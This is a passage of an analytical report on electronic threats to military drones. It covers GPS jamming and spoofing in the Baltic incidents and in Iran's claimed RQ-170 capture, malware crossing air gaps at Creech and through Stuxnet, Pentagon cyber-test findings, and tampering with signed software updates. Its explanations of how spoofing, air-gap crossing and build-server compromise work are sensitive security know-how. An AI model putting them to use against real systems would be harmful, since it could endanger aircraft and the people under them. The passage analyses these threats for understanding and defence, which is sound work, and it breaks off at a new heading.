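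On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down another drone, probably also Ukrainian, over Estonia. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) says that the drone had come from Russian airspace amid "heavy electronic warfare, including GPS spoofing and jamming". According to NATO, quoted in Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026), this was the first missile its Baltic air patrol had fired in defence of the alliance since the Baltic states joined in 2004. The next day, Lithuania's parliament went into shelters when a drone approached Vilnius.

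The incidents continued through the autumn. CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot* (2026) reports that Latvia announced another shoot-down on 8 June and again blamed Russian electronic warfare. On 1 September Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border. One flew towards the city of Narva and then turned back, and another crossed into the south-east, according to Myronyshena's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (2026). In early November, Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported satellite navigation interference along almost all of NATO's eastern flank.

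Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10–11 November, during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, and that one of that night's drone warnings covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports that fighters failed to stop one over Lithuania.

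Latvia's armed forces judged that a stray drone they detected on 1 November was probably a Geran, the Russian version of the Shahed, rather than a Ukrainian drone, according to Teige (2026), in *Latvia Explains the Drone Blast*.

### Deliberate steering or a side effect

When officials call the diversions deliberate, they may mean that Russia knowingly disrupts drones near its neighbours, or that it chooses where the drones go. The public evidence that Russia knowingly disrupts them is fairly good. Estonia and Lithuania report spoofing as well as jamming, and the interference gets worse during Ukrainian attacks. Todd Humphreys, who led the White Sands team, argued in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) that interference from places as far from the front as Kaliningrad is more likely to be offensive. But he was writing about interference with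 aviation, and before the drone incidents of 2026.

The evidence that Russia aims the drones at NATO territory is much weaker. A spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry told Reuters that Kyiv has intelligence of Russia deliberately redirecting them, but Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia for damage that its own drones did to its allies. Marek Kohv, an Estonian security expert who has seen some of the wreckage, doubts that the redirection is deliberate. He thinks Russia mainly jams and points out that some of the drones came down in random places. BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), a reprint of a BBC analysis, quotes him and finds no definitive evidence for any of the explanations. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and considers navigation errors from interference more plausible.

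The experiments on captured drones support the same conclusion. To choose where a drone comes down, Russia would have to track it continuously and adjust the false signals to its route. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones towards north-western Russia, and only a small share have strayed. A spoofer covering a whole region would push drones off course in directions that depend on the false position it broadcasts and each drone's planned route, and some would cross a nearby border.

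Drift alone could explain some of the cases in Latvia and Estonia. A jammed drone that can't measure a 5 m/s crosswind would be 40 km off course in a little over two hours. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine flies its drones close to the Baltic border on purpose, because Russia won't risk firing into NATO territory. Ukraine denies this, but if it's true, even a small error would be enough to take a drone across the border. Drift is a less convincing explanation for the drones found in Lithuania, some 200 to 350 km from the part of Russia they were presumably flying over, unless their routes crossed Belarus.

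The drone that hit the depot at Rēzekne may have picked out the fuel tanks itself, although the hit looks like the strongest evidence for steering because hitting the tanks by chance seems unlikely. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian military's centre for autonomous systems, said that some long-range drones search for targets stored in their memory and might have mistaken the tanks for similar ones in Russia. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* says that nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, the hit didn't require precise steering, because interference only had to bring the drone close enough to see the tanks.

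The antennas in Kaliningrad are also an unlikely cause of this strike. Rēzekne is more than 300 km from the nearest part of Kaliningrad, far beyond the horizon for a low-flying drone. Kohv says most of the drones he has seen were slow types that fly quite low. Transmitters inside Russia, closer to the drones' route, are a better explanation.

Most likely, Russian interference misled many of these drones and Russia accepted the risk to its neighbours without choosing where each one went. Any further intent would matter legally for only some of Russia's obligations, according to an analysis by Just Security, because some rules can be breached without intent. Flight records from a recovered drone could help to settle the question, because a false signal would leave a satellite position that moved smoothly away from the inertial one, whereas jamming would leave a gap. Ukraine was investigating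 in May, but the Baltic security services were withholding details of the wreckage while criminal inquiries continued.

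## The capture of the RQ-170 in Iran

In December 2011 Iran acquired an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone built by Lockheed Martin, and claimed to have captured it electronically. This remains the best-known claim that a country used false navigation signals to capture an enemy's military aircraft.

The basic facts are not disputed. The drone was on a classified CIA mission, according to Defense One's *US to Iran* (2011), and came down near Kashmar in north-eastern Iran, about 225 km from the Afghan border. Most accounts date the loss to 4 or 5 December, although the Pentagon's first statement referred to a drone lost the previous week. On 8 December Iranian state television showed the aircraft almost intact. Four days later President Obama said, "We have asked for it back," AP reported. Iran refused, and its foreign ministry spokesman said the United States should first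 apologise for violating Iranian airspace, according to *Iran rejects U.S. request to return spy drone* (Mostaghim and Zavis, 2011).

### The Iranian and American accounts

Iranian television first announced that the army had shot the drone down, then said that it had taken over the drone's controls, according to The World (2011). On 15 December, The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gave a more detailed account. An unnamed engineer told the paper that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS coordinates, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system showed its home base in Afghanistan. He said this made the drone "land on its own where we wanted it to", without anyone having to break into the control link.

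The engineer was on one of the teams examining the captured aircraft. He says "we" throughout, but he may have heard about the interception second-hand.

A boast made before the capture gives his account some support. In September 2011 General Moharam Gholizadeh, an electronic warfare commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, told the Fars news agency about a project "one step ahead of jamming" that could send a GPS-guided missile to a destination of Iran's choosing. This shows that Iran was working on spoofing, though Gholizadeh didn't describe a success.

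U.S. officials said that the aircraft had malfunctioned and that Iran had not brought it down. One called the engineer's story "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2015). The American account also changed. Officials first said that the operators had lost control of the drone while it was over Afghanistan and that it had drifted across the border, but on 13 December the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said the United States would "absolutely" continue its drone campaign over Iran. The Monitor noted that officials couldn't explain how Iran had obtained the drone intact.

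### Could false GPS signals have misled it?

A military aircraft would normally use the encrypted GPS signal, which Iran couldn't imitate without the key. The engineer claimed that cracking the drone's protected GPS was no harder than hacking Google's security certificates, which he said Iran had also done. Nothing else in the public record supports his claim about the GPS, and a broken military code would have threatened American guided weapons everywhere.

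Readers commenting on Schneier's *More on the Captured U.S. Drone* (2011) suggested an easier method. Iran could have jammed the military GPS signal until the receiver fell back to the civil one, then imitated the civil signal. This would have worked only if the designers let the receiver use civil GPS over hostile territory, and nobody outside the programme knows whether they did. Simply rebroadcasting the encrypted signals wouldn't have been enough, because Iran would have needed an antenna at or near the drone's Afghan base to make the drone calculate its position as that base.

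Robert Densmore, a former U.S. Navy electronic warfare specialist, was more willing to believe the engineer. He told the Monitor that even "combat-grade" GPS is very susceptible to manipulation and that diverting a drone this way was possible, though not easy.

Inertial navigation is a bigger problem for the Iranian account. David Cenciotti, editor of the aviation site The Aviationist, pointed out in the site's *Infographic* (2011) that even some GPS-guided bombs carry inertial units, so it would be strange if such an important drone relied on GPS alone. One of Schneier's readers replied that navigation software tends to give GPS priority over the inertial estimate, so a slowly moving false position could pass for ordinary inertial drift.

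That reply doesn't survive a look at the map. The RQ-170 operated from Kandahar, roughly 800 km from Kashmar. For it to land near Kashmar while its navigation system showed Kandahar, its measured position had to be wrong by that whole distance. A good aircraft inertial unit drifts by about 2 km an hour, so a false signal that stayed within normal drift would have needed

800 km ÷ 2 km per hour = 400 hours

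or more than two weeks. Iran could have done it within one flight only if the software accepted a huge disagreement between GPS and the inertial unit, or if the inertial unit had already failed.

Taking over the receiver unnoticed also requires great precision. UAS Vision's *Experts Rubbish Iran's RQ-170 GPS Hi-jacking Claim*, a reprint from The Register, cites experiments by researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of California, Irvine, who found that the receiver loses its lock on the signal unless the attacker's timing is accurate to within 75 billionths of a second. Radio waves travel 22.5 metres in that time, so the attacker must know the distance to the aircraft at least that accurately. The Monitor had apparently cited the researchers' paper as evidence that spoofing was feasible. Jamming the receiver first avoids the need for such precise timing, but an inertial unit would then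 reveal the jump in position.

Iran also had to find a stealth aircraft. John Bumgarner of the U.S. Cyber Consequences Unit, a non-profit research group, told Iran Times that detecting it would be "almost like science fiction". Cenciotti disagreed, arguing that stealth aircraft are hard to see but not invisible, and that Serbian forces shot down an F-117 because American planners had kept sending these aircraft along the same routes. Iran might also have increased its jamming around nuclear sites without seeing the drone. Jamming would be enough to cut a link, but steering the aircraft to a landing would require tracking it continuously to within metres.

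Todd Humphreys, who later led the White Sands spoofing tests, discussed the claim with Wired that December. Wired judged that the claim "isn't implausible" but that the feat was much harder than Iran suggested, according to the excerpt in the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011). The BBC's *Are drones the next target for hackers?* (2014) counts Humphreys among the original doubters and adds that he would soon "prove himself wrong". That overstates the White Sands results, because the tests involved a small hovering helicopter that used civil GPS.

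### Would the drone have landed by itself?

Cenciotti's main objection, in The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), is that an RQ-170 that loses its link circles until the link returns or the fuel runs out, rather than landing at its base. Local crews land such drones by direct radio because the satellite link is too slow for the last moments of flight. If he is right, a drone with a false position would have circled over Iran instead of landing there.

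The objection is strong, but it depends on a procedure the Air Force hasn't published. Trevithick (2026) reports in *New Details About Secretive RQ-170 Sentinel Drone Squadron Shared With New Award* that details about the activities of one of the two squadrons known to fly the RQ-170 were still very rare in 2026. The Global Hawk, a larger American surveillance drone, already used automatic landing in 2011.

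Cenciotti points out that even if the RQ-170 could land automatically and its programmed procedure called for a landing, it would still have needed the right runway heading and a clear approach. A false offset wouldn't have changed the direction of the drone's approach, so Iran would have needed a long, flat strip aligned with the runway at Kandahar and at almost the same elevation. The desert could provide such a strip. The engineer said that the two elevations nearly matched, and both Kandahar and Kashmar do lie roughly 1,000 metres above sea level. This supports the engineer's account, but anyone with a map could have added the detail afterwards.

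The engineer attributed the damage to the drone's underside to a remaining height difference of a few metres. Television footage showed a dent in the left wing, and anti-American banners hid the undercarriage. A spoofed landing could have caused this damage, but so could any other landing or crash on the drone's belly. The Register suggested a flat spin, in which an aircraft falls while rotating and hits the ground belly first. Cenciotti speculated about a parachute under a hatch on the drone's back. The autopilot could also have kept the wings level during a long glide onto flat ground if it still worked after the engine stopped.

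Breaking Defense noted that a cyberattack would explain the drone's remarkable condition. But some American officials said anonymously that the aircraft had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled and painted it for display. If they are right, the drone's condition is much weaker evidence of a cyberattack.

Missy Cummings, an MIT specialist in drone control, doubted that the aircraft had been hacked. She told The World that the most likely cause was a lost link combined with another fault, such as low fuel or a stalled engine, because the United States had lost several drones that way. She reasoned that a hacker would have landed the drone intact instead of letting it crash. Iran later showed an apparently intact drone on television, which weakens this argument. Her point about earlier losses still holds, and several of the Predator and Reaper accidents fit the same pattern.

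### What has come out since 2011

In February 2013 Iran released footage recovered from the drone's camera, showing it operating from Kandahar. The following year Iran unveiled a copy, the Shahed 171 Simorgh, beside the original. In April 2026 U.S. Central Command released a video that apparently shows an American strike on one of these copies, according to The Aviationist (2026). This evidence confirms that Iran had the aircraft and could read some of its stored data, but it does not show how Iran got the aircraft.

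Iran may well hold evidence that would settle whether false signals misled the drone. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards claimed in 2013 that Iran had "fully decoded" the drone's data. If the drone kept a flight record and it survived, that record should show whether the drone was misled. The security analyst Carr (2011) thought a cyberattack possible and pointed to a recent malware infection at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, but wrote that nobody would know for sure unless Iran presented proof. Nearly 15 years later, Iran has not published a flight record. Secrecy could explain this, although the engineer had already described the method to a newspaper.

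The most direct American public statement since then came from David Deptula, a retired general and former head of Air Force intelligence. He had declined to comment in 2011, but in a 2013 television documentary he said, "There was a problem with the aircraft," and that it had landed where it wasn't supposed to. He had left the service before the drone was lost, so he may not have had first-hand knowledge.

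Cenciotti thought Iran must have played some part, because otherwise it wouldn't have known where to find the drone. One of Schneier's readers repeated a different story, which an Iranian dissident had posted on a website and later deleted. In it, shepherds found a shiny object in the desert and told the police. This third-hand account is weak evidence, but Iran could certainly have found the drone without anyone steering it there.

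The table sets the four main explanations against this evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Level of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran jammed the link and used false GPS signals to land the drone | The engineer's account, the boast of September 2011 and the light damage | Encrypted GPS, inertial navigation, the 800 km error required, the lost-link procedure and the precision of the landing | Mislead |
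| Iran jammed the link and the drone later came down by itself | Jamming is much easier, and circling until the fuel ran out would fit the procedure Cenciotti describes | No independent evidence of jamming | Block |
| The drone malfunctioned without Iranian interference | U.S. officials' statements, Deptula's remark and earlier losses of the same kind | No published investigation, and light damage would take some luck | None |
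| Iran took over the command link | Iranian television's revised claim | The engineer said that Iran didn't need to, and Iranian lawmakers spoke afterwards of still trying to break the drone's code | Command |

The most likely explanation is a malfunction, or jamming followed by a failure. Public evidence can't distinguish the two, because a drone that has lost its link looks much the same from the ground whatever the cause. In Cenciotti's own reconstruction, the drone was jammed, circled and ran out of fuel, and false signals may have pushed it in the wrong direction along the way. Those false signals would also count as "mislead" but wouldn't require a controlled landing. A full spoofed landing would have required several unknown features of the aircraft to favour Iran at once. Even if the engineer told the truth, Iran misled the drone about its position and never commanded it.

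### Iran's other claimed captures

A year after the RQ-170's capture, Iran displayed a ScanEagle, a small American-made surveillance drone, and said it had captured it over the Gulf. The U.S. Navy replied that it had lost none recently. Other countries also fly the ScanEagle, and one that had come down in the sea would look much like a captured one. Iran had a ScanEagle and later built a copy called the Yasir, but the display didn't establish that anyone had taken control of the drone in flight. Iran's 2019 claim to have controlled seven or eight American drones was also unproven.

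Some captures needed no electronic attack. In 2022 an Iranian ship put a tow line on a Saildrone, an unmanned American surveillance boat, and a frigate later lifted two more out of the Red Sea. Iran gave up all three under American pressure, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In September 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States, the Revolutionary Guards seized an underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian officials called it one of the "most modern" of its kind. A U.S. Central Command spokesman said it was an older model that had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, according to Kalra (2026), in *U.S. Central Command Says American Drone Captured by Iran 'Malfunctioned'*. He told DefenseScoop, in *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*, that it had been drifting uselessly since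 then.

American officials do admit some losses. In the same month, they confirmed that Iranian forces had brought down at least two MQ-1 drones, as CBS News reported in *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days* (2026).

The newest claims involve the MQM-170, a cheap target drone made by Griffon Aerospace. On 16 November 2026 the Guards' navy announced that it had disrupted one drone's controls, taken over its flight guidance and landed it intact south of Qeshm Island. It counted this as its fourth MQM-170 and the eighth drone of any type that Iranian air defences had captured intact around Hormuz (Bahtic, 2026, *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz*). PressTV's *Iran captures 10th US drone in Strait of Hormuz using electronic warfare* (2026) announced the tenth on 6 December. Hours later, a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti described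 another as the eleventh MQM-170 (Petrov, 2026, *КСИР*). Petrov probably confused this with the count of all drones, since only four of the first eight were MQM-170s.

These claims are technically more believable than the one about the RQ-170. A cheap target drone is less likely to carry military GPS and a good inertial unit, and Iran appears able to interfere with navigation in the area. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), a study of false ship positions, classes the evidence of GPS spoofing at Hormuz as corroborated and notes earlier Iranian interference. The appearance of several intact drones of one type within weeks also suggests a more regular cause than chance breakdowns.

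But the United States may be sending these drones expecting to lose them. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggests they could be useful for provoking Iran's air defences so that American forces can collect intelligence on them. A drone on such a flight might lose its link or run out of fuel and come down gently without Iranian interference. The Guards claim "command", but an intact airframe is equally consistent with "block" or "mislead".

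## Malware in ground control stations and the limits of air gaps

A protected command link doesn't stop malware from infecting the computers used to fly a drone, so armed forces try to keep these computers off any network that outsiders can reach. The strictest method is an air gap, which means the computers have no network connection to the outside world.

An air gap prevents the most common kind of intrusion, in which a remote attacker finds a vulnerable machine over the internet and breaks in. But a drone control station can't be completely isolated. It exchanges radio signals with the aircraft, and its crew use text chat to talk to other units, so some of its computers have to be on military networks. In practice, the gap mainly separates the flight-control computers from the internet and ordinary office machines.

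Data also has to cross the gap, because crews need new maps and mission files before a flight and analysts want the recorded video afterwards. Without a network connection, someone has to carry the data across, usually on a portable drive. Malware can travel the same way, by copying itself onto a drive plugged into an infected computer and running when someone uses that drive in another.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warns that attackers could reach air-gapped weapons through USB devices and compact discs. Several programme officials had told GAO that their weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct internet connection. GAO pointed out that attackers could also get in through less obvious routes, such as radio and radar receivers.

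### The infection at Creech Air Force Base

In early October 2011, *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* (Shachtman, 2011) revealed a malware infection at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew Predators and Reapers over Afghanistan and other war zones. The Wired article relied on three unnamed sources. The following week, Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) confirmed the infection but disputed much of the article's account.

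| | Shachtman | Air Force Space Command |
|---|---|---|
| Type of malware | A keylogger, which records every key a user presses | A "credential stealer", which takes usernames and passwords |
| Infected computers | The drone "cockpits", including classified and unclassified machines | A stand-alone Windows network for mission support, separate from flight control |
| Discovery | Nearly two weeks before the article, by a military security program | On 15 September, by the 24th Air Force, on portable hard drives |
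| Removal | "We keep wiping it off, and it keeps coming back" | Isolated, with cleaning begun |
| Effect | No missions stopped and no confirmed loss of secrets | Control of the aircraft "never in question" |

The two descriptions of the malware overlap, because many credential stealers get passwords by recording keystrokes. An anonymous defence official said that criminals routinely used this program to steal logins from people who gamble or play games such as Mafia Wars online, according to News Tribune's *Military computer virus wasn't directed at drones*. That suggests the infection was an accident. The Air Force said the malware was "not designed to transmit data or video", which is odd for a program that steals passwords for someone else's use. Perhaps officials meant only that it wasn't built to send out mission data.

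The disagreement about which computers the malware infected may also be partly about wording. Hennigan reports in *Air Force says drone computer virus poses ‘no threat’* that the infected system ran backup power supplies, environmental controls and workstations. Wired's sources may have used "cockpit" to mean all the equipment around the crew, while the Air Force was talking about the computers that fly the aircraft. Even on the official account, the infected machines were "part of the ground control system", and the malware had reached them without a network connection.

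Hennigan noted that the Air Force never answered the claim that the malware kept coming back, and Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011) points out that the Air Force didn't say whether technicians had removed the malware. The portable drives offer a simple explanation for the reported recurrence. Crews used them to load map updates and move mission video between computers, according to the AFP report *US Air Force calls drone fleet virus a 'nuisance'* (2011). If technicians cleaned a computer and someone then plugged in an infected drive, the malware would return. eWeek's *U.S. Strategic Drone Fleet Infected by Stealthy Keylogger Malware* gives the same explanation.

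Wired and the Air Force contradict each other most directly over how the 24th Air Force, the unit then responsible for defending the service's networks, learned of the malware. *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* (Shachtman, 2011) reported that Creech officials kept the problem to themselves for two weeks and that the 24th learned of it from Wired. The Air Force said the next day that the 24th had found the malware first and had then told Creech. Both accounts could be partly true, since a source involved in network operations had told Shachtman, "It was not highlighted to us," which is consistent with a routine alert that never reached senior staff. Neither side published records that would settle the question.

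On either account, the malware could have collected passwords, and a keylogger on a crew workstation could also have recorded chat messages about targets. That would count as "watch" on the scale of compromise, but only if the stolen data reached someone who could use it. Neither account describes a way for the malware to send commands to an aircraft, which would have required reaching the flight-control computers with code written for their particular software.

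The case is still worrying, because a common program that probably wasn't aimed at the military got in through routine work. The Air Force said its tools detect "this type of malware as soon as it appears", but such tools work best on malware that somebody has already catalogued. A program written specifically for Creech might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Agent.btz and Stuxnet

The U.S. military already knew that portable drives could be dangerous. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malware spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. Two years later William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the breach in *Defending a New Domain* and blamed a foreign intelligence agency (Lynn, 2010). He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs Live* that a thumb drive had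 carried data from the unclassified networks to the classified ones, and that until then officials "did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

The malware, a worm called agent.btz, reached hundreds of thousands of Defense Department computers, according to F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011). U.S. Strategic Command banned flash drives in 2008, then allowed them again in 2010 for essential uses only. Creech was one of the bases exempt from the restrictions on removable drives, according to a fuller copy of Wired's article on the website Transcend. F. E. Warren complained in October 2011 that many people were still plugging unauthorised devices into Air Force computers.

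Some of the troops who had fought the worm doubted that spies had sent it. It was a variant of a three-year-old, fairly harmless program (Shachtman, 2010, *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*). But nobody disputed that it had reached classified machines. If the doubters were right, the worm crossed the air gap without anyone targeting those machines, much as the Creech malware seems to have done.

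Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, shows what a well-prepared attacker can do across an air gap. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection. It spread on portable drives, among other ways, and searched for industrial controllers set up exactly like those at Natanz. When it found them, it changed the speed of the centrifuges, probably destroying about a thousand, while showing the operators normal readings. On the scale for drones, this would be both "command" and "mislead". Stuxnet could report to its makers from infected machines that had internet access, but the sabotage didn't depend on a live connection.

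### What an intruder behind an air gap still lacks

Stuxnet's makers had to work out nearly everything in advance, because malware that crosses an air gap has to carry all its instructions with it. An intruder with a live connection can see what happens and try something else, but nobody can correct malware behind an air gap if the target runs an unexpected software version.

A return channel, some way for the malware to send information back, would solve part of this problem. Portable drives can provide one if they travel in both directions, as they do when crews bring maps in and take video out. The malware hides its findings on an outgoing drive and waits for someone to plug that drive into a connected computer. This is very slow. If a drive goes in each morning and comes out each evening, the intruder gets one question and one answer a day:

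100 steps × 1 day per step = 100 days

Over a live connection, the same 100 steps might take an afternoon. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have also made infected computers leak data through fan noise and radio emissions from their cables, but these methods usually need a nearby receiver, which is hard to place on a guarded base.

Timing an attack is even harder, because an intruder without a live connection can't order the malware to act during a particular battle. Its author has to choose a trigger beforehand, such as a date or a reading that the malware can check. This worked at Natanz because the centrifuges did much the same thing for months. A Reaper's route, weapons and crew can change with every flight, and the aircraft may be in a hangar on the chosen date.

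An intruder also uses feedback to learn whether an attack worked. Without a return channel, an intruder who has altered a control station doesn't know whether the change is still there or whether technicians have rebuilt the computer, so it would be risky to plan an operation around it.

These handicaps make advance knowledge of the target more valuable, and people often keep it on computers that have no air gap. In June 2018 researchers at Recorded Future, a security company, found a hacker offering Reaper documents on a criminal forum for about $150 to $200. The hacker had searched the internet for routers that still used their default login settings, and had used one of them to reach the computer of a captain in a Reaper maintenance unit at Creech. The files included maintenance course books and a list of airmen assigned to the unit.

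The books could have helped a buyer learn how the Reaper's parts fit together, though they weren't classified and wouldn't have let the buyer fly one. The list identified people who worked on the aircraft and might be worth deceiving. The low price suggests the seller had little idea what a hostile intelligence service might pay.

### What official cyber tests found

The Pentagon's own tests are the best public evidence of how weapons hold up once an attacker has access. GAO reviewed reports from 2012 to 2017 on tests in which teams tried to break into weapons, and found that nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws an enemy could use to undermine their missions. One two-person team gained initial access in an hour and full control in a day. Another team made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third took over the operators' terminals and could watch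 their screens in real time, which is feedback that an air gap is meant to deny an attacker.

The testers mostly used simple methods. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times mean little, because a determined enemy could spend months trying to break in. In one system, the developers had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws that an earlier test had found.

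Operators were also poor at noticing intruders. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. In another test, operators weren't suspicious when the team rebooted their system, because it often crashed. One intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it.

GAO didn't name the weapons, so the results can't be applied to any particular drone. All were still in development, and their makers may have fixed some of the flaws before delivery. But the tests didn't cover the full range of threats, and a foreign intelligence service would have more time and better tools than most of the test teams.

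One system satisfactorily kept out remote users but failed to stop insiders and "near-siders", people who are not authorised to use a system but can physically reach it, such as visitors on a ship tour. An air gap offers little protection against either group. It can also delay security fixes, because someone has to carry each update to the isolated computer. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days, but that full testing alone could take months.

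The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has more recent figures on whether weapons survive attack. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers cyber assessments during development, and its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) covers the cuts the defence secretary ordered at DOT&E in May 2025.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
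| Systems that DOT&E judged survivable | 40 of 132 (fiscal years 2016–24) | 6 of 12 (fiscal year 2025) |
| Rapid-development programmes that did or planned key cyber assessments before moving to their next stage | 3 of 12 (2025 audit) | 4 of 19 (2026 audit) |
| Weapons and other systems on DOT&E's oversight list | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |
| DOT&E civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
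| Posts in DOT&E's cyber assessment programme | 10 (May 2025) | 9 (January 2026), after a fall to 5 |

The share of survivable systems rose from 30 to 50 percent, but 12 systems are too few to show a trend. If the true share had stayed at 30 percent, a group of 12 would still contain six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. "Survivable" also covers threats other than hacking, although DOT&E attributes the failures mainly to cyber weaknesses. DOT&E says its evidence is limited partly because some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers.

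GAO found that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had carried out cyber assessments before key stages of development. Late testing makes flaws harder to fix. The Pentagon issued new testing guidance in June 2025 and February 2026, too late to affect these results. Radio attacks, which an air gap doesn't stop, also remain a problem. DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" ones caused critical mission disruptions in fiscal year 2023.

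Most programmes also have no strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a system verifies every request for access, including those from inside its own network. Zero trust would make it harder for malware to spread after crossing an air gap. Some programmes told GAO they had no strategy because their system had no network connectivity, but malware infected the stand-alone network at Creech even though it had no outside connection.

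The cuts at DOT&E could make future results harder to interpret. The cyber assessment programme has regained most of its posts, but employees warned that losing experts makes weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Results for individual drones are already often secret. DOT&E's initial assessment of how well the MQ-4C Triton, the Navy's large surveillance drone, withstands cyberattack is in a classified report.

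## Maintenance, mission data and software updates as ways in

Malware can get into a drone unit's computers through the files the unit regularly installs from outside, even if strangers have no access to those computers. Mechanics load firmware, planners load maps and routes, and the control station gets new versions of its flight software. If an intruder has already tampered with one of these files, the unit's own staff will carry it across the air gap, as crews at Creech apparently did with portable drives.

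### From the developer's machine to the aircraft

A software update typically goes through six stages.

1. **Developer's machine.** A programmer changes the source code, the human-readable form of the program. A colleague usually reviews the change, and automatic tests check that the program still works. An intruder on this machine can add code under the programmer's name. If the reviewer misses it, every later stage treats it as genuine.
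2. **Build server.** This computer turns the source code into the file that customers will run. Testers check that the file works, but they may not check that it contains only what the source code describes. An intruder here can add something that no reviewer ever sees.
3. **Signing.** The maker marks the file with a secret key, so that devices can check who issued it before installing it. The signing system should check that an authorised person or machine made the request, but it can't tell whether the file is harmless.
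4. **Distribution server.** Customers download the file from here. If their software checks signatures properly, an intruder can only withhold updates or offer old ones. If it doesn't, the intruder can replace the update with anything.
5. **Control station.** The installer checks the signature, and a careful unit tries the update on a spare station first. Malware here can read mission plans, falsify the display and send orders with the station's own valid keys.
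6. **Aircraft.** The station or a mechanic's laptop passes new firmware to the drone, which should check the signature again before running it. Malicious firmware that gets through can fly the drone and send the operator false readings.

The first stage of review depends on people who usually trust each other. In 2024 a contributor to XZ Utils, a compression program used in many Linux systems, added a backdoor, or hidden way into computers running it. The contributor had spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the program. A Microsoft engineer found the backdoor because logins had become about half a second slower.

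A drone maker also depends on updates from its own suppliers. CubePilot, an Australian autopilot maker, took a business portal offline after a "security incident" and told customers not to log in to any of its services, according to Defence Connect's *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’*. Australian Aviation's *Aussie UAS supplier warns of suspected cyber attack* reports that nobody had claimed responsibility and that the company wouldn't share more information. An intruder who altered the firmware at such a supplier could reach the products of several drone makers, though this incident isn't evidence that anyone altered CubePilot's.

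### Why signing fails if the intruder controls the signer

To sign a file, the maker reduces it to a short fingerprint with a function such as SHA-256, then signs the fingerprint with the secret key. Each customer's device calculates the fingerprint of the file it received and checks it against the signature. If someone changed the file after the maker signed it, the check fails and the device rejects the update.

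If an intruder on the build server swaps the file for a malicious one before signing, the signer calculates the malicious file's fingerprint and signs that. The cryptography still works correctly, so every customer's device gets the same fingerprint, finds that the signature matches and installs the malware. Keeping the secret key in a tamper-resistant chip doesn't help, because the intruder doesn't need to steal the key if the signer uses it to sign whatever the build server sends.

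In 2020 intruders tampered with software updates from SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. The U.S. government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Their malware on the company's build server replaced a piece of source code during each build. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates, and about 18,000 customers downloaded them. The intruders then broke further into roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The tampered updates had been available for months when FireEye, a security company and itself a victim, discovered them.

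Attackers can also steal the signing key. Stuxnet installed drivers with valid signatures made with keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 might allow a third approach, forging signatures without breaking into the maker's systems, if the maker uses an affected algorithm.

### Why one update can reach a whole fleet

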